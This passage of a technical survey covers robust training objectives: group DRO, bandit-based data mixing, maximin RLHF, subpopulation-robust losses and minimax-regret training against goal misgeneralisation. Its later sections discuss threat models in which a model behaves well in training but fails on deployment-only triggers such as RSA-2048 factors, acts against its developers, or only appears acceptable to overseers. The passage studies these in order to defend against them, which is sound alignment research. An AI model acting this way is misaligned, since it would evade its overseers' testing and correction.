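and trains on the source with the highest. Here $\hat\mu_k$ is an average of the source's past losses in which each loss counts less by a factor $\beta$ per step, $N_k$ is the number of past batches from the source, discounted in the same way, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If $\beta = 0.99$, then $N_k$ halves after 69 steps without a batch from source $k$, and the bonus grows by 41%, so the sampler eventually returns to a neglected source. In the experiments, Zang and colleagues also randomise the choice so that one batch can mix sources, smooth the losses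 further and sample more evenly early in training.

Zang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, if every source's loss is convex in the parameters and the losses and gradients are bounded. The exponents come from balancing two terms that depend on the learning rate $\eta$. A small $\eta$ slows the model's learning, which adds about $1/\eta$ to the regret, while a large $\eta$ makes the losses change faster than the sampler can track them, which adds about $\eta^{1/3}K^{1/3}T$. The two terms are equal when $\eta = K^{-1/4}T^{-3/4}$. The bound on regret per step shrinks like $(K/T)^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. They also prove that no method with the same limited feedback can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

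As with group DRO, the guarantee for a single model applies to the averaged parameters, not the final ones. The average may give later steps more weight, but under the theorem's conditions, the first step's weight is at least 37% of the last step's.

Zang and colleagues counted how often the source with the worst smoothed loss or reward changed per 1,000 steps. The average was 41 in supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), 31 in preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and 20 in reinforcement learning. The counts ranged from 3 to 124 in supervised fine-tuning and from 0 to 32 in reinforcement learning. Frequent changes don't prove that a fixed mixture would fail, because the worst contexts usually tie at a worst-case optimum, so small fluctuations can keep changing which one is worst even after the model has stopped improving.

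The accuracies at the final checkpoint are better evidence about the models a developer would deploy. DUCB (discounted upper confidence bound) is the new sampler:

| Training | Model | Worst source, equal sampling | Worst source, DUCB | Average, equal sampling | Average, DUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15% | 28.52% | 39.36% | 37.89% |
| Supervised | Llama3.1-8B | 22.07% | 24.22% | 25.98% | 25.29% |
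| Preference | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76% | 79.33% | 80.53% | 81.59% |
| Preference | Llama3.2-3B | 73.79% | 77.42% | 81.06% | 81.88% |
| Reinforcement, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89% | 21.81% | 28.98% | 28.74% |
| Reinforcement, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.91% | 84.88% | 84.08% | 87.74% |

Worst-source accuracy rose in all six settings, by 1.4 to 7.0 points, while average accuracy fell in three, by at most 1.5 points. Zang and colleagues report repeated runs only for preference training of Qwen2.5-3B, where the gain over three random seeds was 2.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0. The supervised results come from mathematics and instruction-following tests that differ from the training sources, so they also depend on how well the training transfers.

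DUCB wasn't always the best choice. On Qwen2.5-3B, a method that first trains a specialist model for each source reached 80.25% on the worst source. On Llama3.2-3B, fixed weights based on the losses after 100 steps of equal sampling reached 80.24%, 2.8 points above DUCB. Fixed weights chosen the same way reached only 75.00% on Qwen2.5-3B, below equal sampling. Good fixed weights can therefore beat a changing mixture, but this way of finding them was unreliable.

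Adjusting group weights can also hurt performance. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using 1,268 training sentences. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the main labels by an average of 1.9 points. Their version raises the weight only of groups that stay hard over time, caps the increase and never reduces the weight of easy groups. It beat ordinary fine-tuning at all four sizes.

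### Annotators with conflicting preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a reward model to people's choices between answers and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) treats groups of annotators as the contexts. It learns a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and trains one policy $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

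where the last term penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The paper argues that RLHF with a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences. But if the policy can be any distribution over answers, some fixed weighted sum of the groups' rewards does have the maximin policy as its only optimum. The penalty supplies the missing curvature, as the entropy bonus did in the two-state example.

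Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y, and the original model gives each half the time. Group 1's reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y, while group 2's is 0 for X and 2 for Y. With $\beta = 0.1$, the maximin policy gives X two-thirds of the time, so both groups have an expected reward of 0.67. Weights of about 0.69 and 0.31 on the two rewards produce this policy. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce a policy that gives X 92% of the time, which lowers group 2's expected reward to 0.15.

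*MPO* (2025) likewise connects the maximin objective to weighted-sum training by minimising over the weights. It combines policies already trained on separate preferences. In the idealised problem, this needs no further training once the weights are known, because the optimal policy for the weighted sum is the product of the groups' optimal policies, each raised to the power of its group's weight, then rescaled.

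Choosing a common scale is harder because choices between answers depend only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 1 to both of group 2's rewards predicts the same choices, but group 2's expected reward is then never below group 1's, so the maximin policy gives X almost every time. Subtracting each group's expected reward under the original model removes the arbitrary constant, but in this example the maximin policy is then the original model. This can happen whenever the current model sets the baseline.

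## Contexts that nobody listed before training

A guarantee over a list of contexts covers only those contexts and mixtures of them. A developer without a list can instead train the model to perform well on every subpopulation above a chosen size. That objective becomes more pessimistic as the size shrinks, and it still covers only inputs that could have come up in training. To cover other inputs, the developer has to generate or describe new situations, and the model may fail in any that this process misses.

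### What a list covers

Suppose a model has an error rate of at most 5% in each of several hospitals, and 10% of each hospital's patients are over 80. Any mixture of these hospitals also has 10% of its patients over 80. If all the model's errors are on patients over 80, it may be wrong about half of those patients. Its error rate would then be 25% in a new hospital where half the patients are over 80.

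The loss in a new context is at most $B$ times the guaranteed loss, provided that losses are never negative and no kind of example is more than $B$ times as common there as in some mixture of the listed contexts. Here the over-80s are five times as common as before, so the highest possible loss is 5 × 5% = 25%. But if the new hospital treats children and none of the listed ones did, $B$ is infinite and the guarantee sets no limit on the loss. The theorem for infinite families of contexts doesn't help, because the developer still has to specify the family before training.

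### Leaving one group out of group DRO

Sometimes the missing group is in the training data but nobody has labelled it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the medically important groups of patients changed with new variants, vaccination and treatments. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves a limited result about what group DRO does in this situation.

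They assume that the population divides into at least two groups, each with positive probability, and that the ERM and group DRO problems both have solutions in the available class. The ERM model here is one with the lowest average loss over the whole population, so sampling error plays no part. Then there is at least one group whose omission from group DRO has at least one of these consequences:

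- The ERM model is also a solution of the incomplete group DRO problem.
- Some solution of the incomplete problem has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ERM model does.

With two groups, if group DRO leaves out group 1, it minimises only the loss on group 2. Unless the ERM model already does that, the group DRO model has a lower loss on group 2. It must then have a higher loss on group 1, because otherwise its average loss would be lower than ERM's, and ERM minimises the average.

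With more groups, the effect depends on which one is missing. Suppose three groups are equally common and only two models are available:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.333 |
| Alternative | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.343 |

Group DRO on the other two groups selects the alternative no matter which group the developer forgets. This helps the forgotten group if it is group 1 or group 2, but if it is group 3, its loss rises from 0.10 to 0.38. The proposition guarantees only that some group of this kind exists, or that group DRO need not improve on ERM. It doesn't establish that omitting a group usually does harm, or how much harm it does.

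Gourabathina and colleagues also propose a method, MARLA, that needs no group labels. It starts from an ERM model and gives more weight to held-out examples where the model assigned a low probability to the correct answer. It then finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which these examples vary most, and corrects the classifier only along those directions. Without group labels for training or model selection, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Its gain over ERM was 6.1 points on intensive-care records, where ERM scored 72.1%, but only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where ERM scored 93.3%. These results cover only groups that the researchers could name afterwards, and MARLA gives no guarantee for any others.

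### Guarding every subpopulation above a given size

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, replace the list with a minimum size. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in the population, and let $\mu_\theta(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$, averaged over the possible correct answers. A distribution $Q$ is a subpopulation of size at least $\alpha$ if $P$ is a mixture in which $Q$ has a share of at least $\alpha$. The worst loss over all such subpopulations is

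$$\sup_Q \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\mu_\theta(x)] = \inf_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\max(\mu_\theta(x) - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$ consists of the inputs with the highest expected losses, so this is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses. Investors measure risk with the same quantity and call it conditional value at risk. A loss belongs to the worst fraction if it is above $\eta$.

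Suppose a model receives ten equally common kinds of input. Its expected losses are 0.90, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 on four of them, and 0.05 on each of the other six. To guard every subpopulation of at least 20%, we set $\eta$ to 0.20. The losses on two kinds of input exceed $\eta$, by 0.70 and 0.20. Each kind makes up a tenth of the population, so the expected excess is 0.09. Dividing this by 0.2, the minimum subpopulation share, gives 0.45, and adding $\eta$ gives 0.65, which is the mean of the two highest losses, 0.90 and 0.40. The table compares this uneven model with one whose loss is 0.30 on every input.

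| Guarded fraction | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plain average) | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

As the guarded fraction shrinks, the objective depends on fewer and harder inputs, and not on how well the model does on the rest. Guarding half the population is enough to select the even model, although its average loss is 0.11 higher. To protect the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, a developer would have to guard a fraction of about 1.2%. The objective would then depend on the hardest 1.2% of the images, whether or not they show waterbirds on land.

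If the losses are convex in the parameters, minimising over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together is a single convex problem. The maximum over infinitely many subpopulations then becomes one ordinary objective with one extra number, $\eta$, to fit. But the developer has to know $\mu_\theta(x)$, which is difficult because most datasets contain only one answer for each input.

If the objective uses the loss on each example instead, the worst examples are often just those with noisy labels. Suppose a random 20% of the recorded labels are wrong, and a model always gives the true answer. Its expected error is 20% on every input, so its error rate on the worst subpopulation is also 20%. But averaging the worst 20% of the individual losses gives an error rate of 100%, because those are exactly the examples with wrong labels. With losses of 0 or 1, this version also never ranks a model above one with a lower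 overall error rate, which is the same problem as with bending each example's loss.

Duchi and colleagues show the same problem in a regression where 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have noisy answers, while the other 15% lie to the left and have noise-free answers. Ordinary training fits the right side and has an average absolute error of 1.0 on the left, compared with 0.8 on the right. Training against the worst individual examples mostly selects noisy points on the right. Only the version based on expected losses finds a line that fits both sides.

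Asking several people to label each input is one way to estimate the expected losses. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, the error in the estimated worst-case loss of a fixed model shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$. When repeated labels aren't available, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the input and minimise an upper bound on the worst case. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, the error term in their guarantee can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. With 10 dimensions, halving it would take 2,048 times as much data. Their experiments on text similarity and predicting reoffending went better than this suggests, and they consider the bound conservative.

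The basic method also assumes that the correct answer depends on the input in the same way in every subpopulation. This is reasonable when annotators produce the label from the input alone. It may fail when predicting reoffending, where income or location can affect the outcome without being in the data. Two groups with identical inputs can then have different error rates, and no objective based only on the inputs can separate them. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to this case, but the bounds become looser as the unrecorded factors matter more.

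### Testing a finished model without a list

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the same quantity to test a model instead of training it. The developer chooses some attributes, such as age and race, and the method looks for the worst subpopulation that those attributes can define. It uses part of the test data to fit a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes. It then averages the worst fraction of the predicted losses on the rest of the data, correcting for prediction errors.

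Because the attributes can combine in any way, the developer doesn't have to guess which combination matters. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, prediction error varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either one. A developer who wants the model to work for patients of every race aged 50 or over can set the guarded fraction $\alpha$ to 5%, because the smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the warfarin data.

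A developer with a threshold for acceptable loss can instead look for the smallest fraction of the population at which the worst-case loss still meets it. For the uneven model above and a threshold of 0.50, this is 30%, since the three worst losses average exactly 0.50. The model is acceptable for any subpopulation that the attributes can define and that makes up at least 30% of the population. A customer whose clinic serves 5% of the population can see that this guarantee doesn't cover them.

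Testing is easier than training here. Duchi and colleagues' training procedure must solve a convex problem with $n^2$ variables for every gradient step, and a deep network may fit the training data so closely that its losses there no longer show where it is weak. A test on separate data avoids both problems. But it can't cover a deployment context with inputs that the test population never contains, because such a context isn't a subpopulation of the test population.

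### Acceptable behaviour on every input

As the guarded fraction approaches zero, the requirement comes closer to applying to every input. Some alignment researchers want this because a sufficiently capable system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails. Retraining corrects ordinary mistakes, but not a failure in which the system disables the people or tools that would retrain it.

Minimising the largest ordinary loss over all inputs would be hopeless, since some questions have no answer that any model could find. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, therefore separates two requirements. The model should perform well on average, and it should behave acceptably on every input. Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, adopts Christiano's two conditions for what can count as acceptable:

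1. A model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward is good enough.
2. Requiring acceptable behaviour doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. The first condition stops the developer from defining acceptability so loosely that a disaster would qualify, and the second from defining it so strictly that it amounts to solving the whole task. Written as an optimisation problem, the goal is

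$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(\theta, x) = 0 \;\text{ for every input } x$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $c$ is 1 if the model behaves unacceptably on $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is a threshold requirement with one context for each possible input.

The simplest way to try to fold a worst-case guarantee into one objective is to add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but argues that it isn't enough. The penalty gives only an average-case guarantee, which holds as long as deployment inputs have the same distribution as training inputs.

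Hubinger also calculates how weak the guarantee is even then. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all of $n$ training steps, and every step has the same unknown chance of failure. If all values of this chance were equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in $m$ deployment steps is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million training steps without a failure, a million deployment steps carry a 50% risk of failure. To keep the risk at 1%, the developer could run the model for only about 10,000 steps. The risk is much lower if a disaster requires more than one failure. If it requires two, the risk of disaster over the same 10,000 steps is about 0.01%.

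### Searching for failures

In adversarial training, an adversary searches directly for the rare inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. This is the same two-player game, except that the adversary chooses from all inputs instead of a short list of contexts.

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether adversarial training could make rare, high-stakes failures less likely. The model became more robust to the kinds of adversary in the study, with no loss of performance on ordinary inputs. This doesn't show how the model would respond to an adversary that searches differently or for much longer. If it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure, a year of searching finds about 24 failures, and a deployment that tries inputs a million times as fast finds about 20 more in a year.

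Some inputs are also impossible to produce in advance. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to find its factors. A model could behave well except when its input contains the factors. It can recognise them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to solve the challenge to produce such an input. A model could use the date in a similar way to tell deployment from training. *Giving AIs safe motivations* discusses inputs that give an AI system a real opportunity to act successfully against its developers. A developer can't safely create many such situations to see what happens.

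Christiano's proposed solution, relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. For example, "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is valid, but "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because by definition no model could be acceptable on those. The descriptions have to be restricted enough that a model can behave acceptably on all of them, but general enough that the adversary can easily find one that exposes a failure if one exists.

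Hubinger replaces the restriction with probabilities. Let $A$ be the event that a deployment input fits the adversary's description, and $U$ the event that the model behaves unacceptably. The penalty is

$$P(A) \times P(U \mid A)$$

If a description fits one deployment input in 1,000 and the model would fail on half of those, the penalty is 0.0005, the product of the two probabilities. An amplified version of the model (the model with extra help, such as human overseers) chooses the description and estimates both probabilities. Far-fetched descriptions get a low penalty because they are unlikely, so nobody has to forbid them.

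The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to a failure. It can't exceed the total probability of failure, and it equals the total only if the description covers every failure. If the model fails on another 0.0004 of inputs for an unrelated reason, the adversary needs a description that covers both kinds of failure, or the penalty will be too low. Weighting by probability also replaces a requirement on every input with an estimate of how often the model will fail in deployment, which is an average, as in ordinary training. The advantage over ordinary training is that the estimate can include inputs nobody has been able to sample.

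The method then depends on how accurately the overseer can estimate the model's behaviour on inputs that the overseer can't produce either. This will probably require tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. Training against the overseer's judgement may also produce a model that merely looks acceptable to the overseer. A later plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has the same general form. It would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to remain accurate even for a model that training had optimised against it.

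Verification would avoid the search for inputs that cause unacceptable behaviour by proving that none exist. But it may take orders of magnitude more queries to the model than training does, and the ratio could get worse in more complex environments. Verification might add little to the total computation if every model has an acceptable one close to it and the task uses almost all of the model's capacity. It is an open question whether a definition of acceptability can be this easy to meet and still rule out disasters.

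### When a model learns the wrong goal

Christiano also distinguishes benign failures, in which a system copes badly with a new situation, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. When a malign failure appears in a new environment, reinforcement-learning researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this failure is possible under an approximate version of the usual training objective but not under an approximate version of minimax regret.

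Their main example is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the proxy goal "go to the corner" earns nearly as much reward as the true goal "go to the cheese". Each maze, or level, is one context. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal.

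Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and every level is either $C$-distinguishing or non-distinguishing. The $C$-distinguishing levels make up a share $p$ of the training levels and a larger share $q$ of the deployment levels. The first theorem concerns training that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest expected return. If $p \le \varepsilon$, some policy meets this standard and is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its return on the true goal there is more than $qC$ below the best possible. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses no return on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its expected training return is at most $p$ below the highest.

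For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner can earn 99% of the possible reward. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the mouse may earn nothing. The theorem shows that such a policy passes, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

The second theorem replaces expected return with the largest expected regret over all levels. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return on every deployment distribution over those levels. Because the policy sees which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. The corner-seeking mouse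 has a regret close to 1 in some mazes, so it fails this test however rare those mazes are.

A policy that exactly maximised expected return would also be optimal in every level that has a positive probability in training. The advantage of minimax regret is that a small error in the optimisation can't leave the policy with high regret in a rare level.

As in supervised learning, the choice of regret rather than raw return as the objective matters. Some mazes have no path to the cheese, so every policy earns zero there. Maximising the lowest return would then rate all policies equally, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this objective can permit goal misgeneralisation.

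For the guarantee to hold, the developer must be able to train in the levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one once the adversary finds them, but doesn't need to know the proxy goal or those levels beforehand. The reward must also be correct in those levels, although rewards are most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. If the agent can't see everything about its level, the bound has to include the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is below the maximum, the bound gets worse in proportion to the shortfall.

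### Three grid worlds and an imperfect adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simple grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing training levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then measured the agent's return on levels that were almost all distinguishing. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, needed the following shares to avoid the failure:

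| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and earned a high return on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had learned to navigate, but towards the wrong object.

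Two methods approximated minimax regret. The first, robust prioritised level replay, stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. The second, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. Both need an estimate of the best return possible on each level. A general estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, while an "oracle" calculated the true maximum with a graph algorithm.

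In the Cheese in the Corner environment, every combination of method and estimator avoided the failure when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. In most cases the adversary selected distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the training distribution, as the theory predicts.

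According to the second theorem, the share of distinguishing levels shouldn't matter, but each of the other combinations failed when that share fell below some threshold. Level replay can store only levels it has already drawn, so it has few distinguishing levels to replay when they are very rare.

Estimating regret caused a different problem in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing levels have ten keys but only three chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by chance. The general estimator then underestimates the best possible return, which makes a level with high regret appear to have little. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The oracle solved the problem, but only because a graph algorithm can solve these small mazes exactly. A developer who could calculate the best possible return on a realistic task would already know much about how to perform it.

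In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could never turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original training distribution. The developer had to supply an editing tool that could move the cheese, but not a list of mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner.
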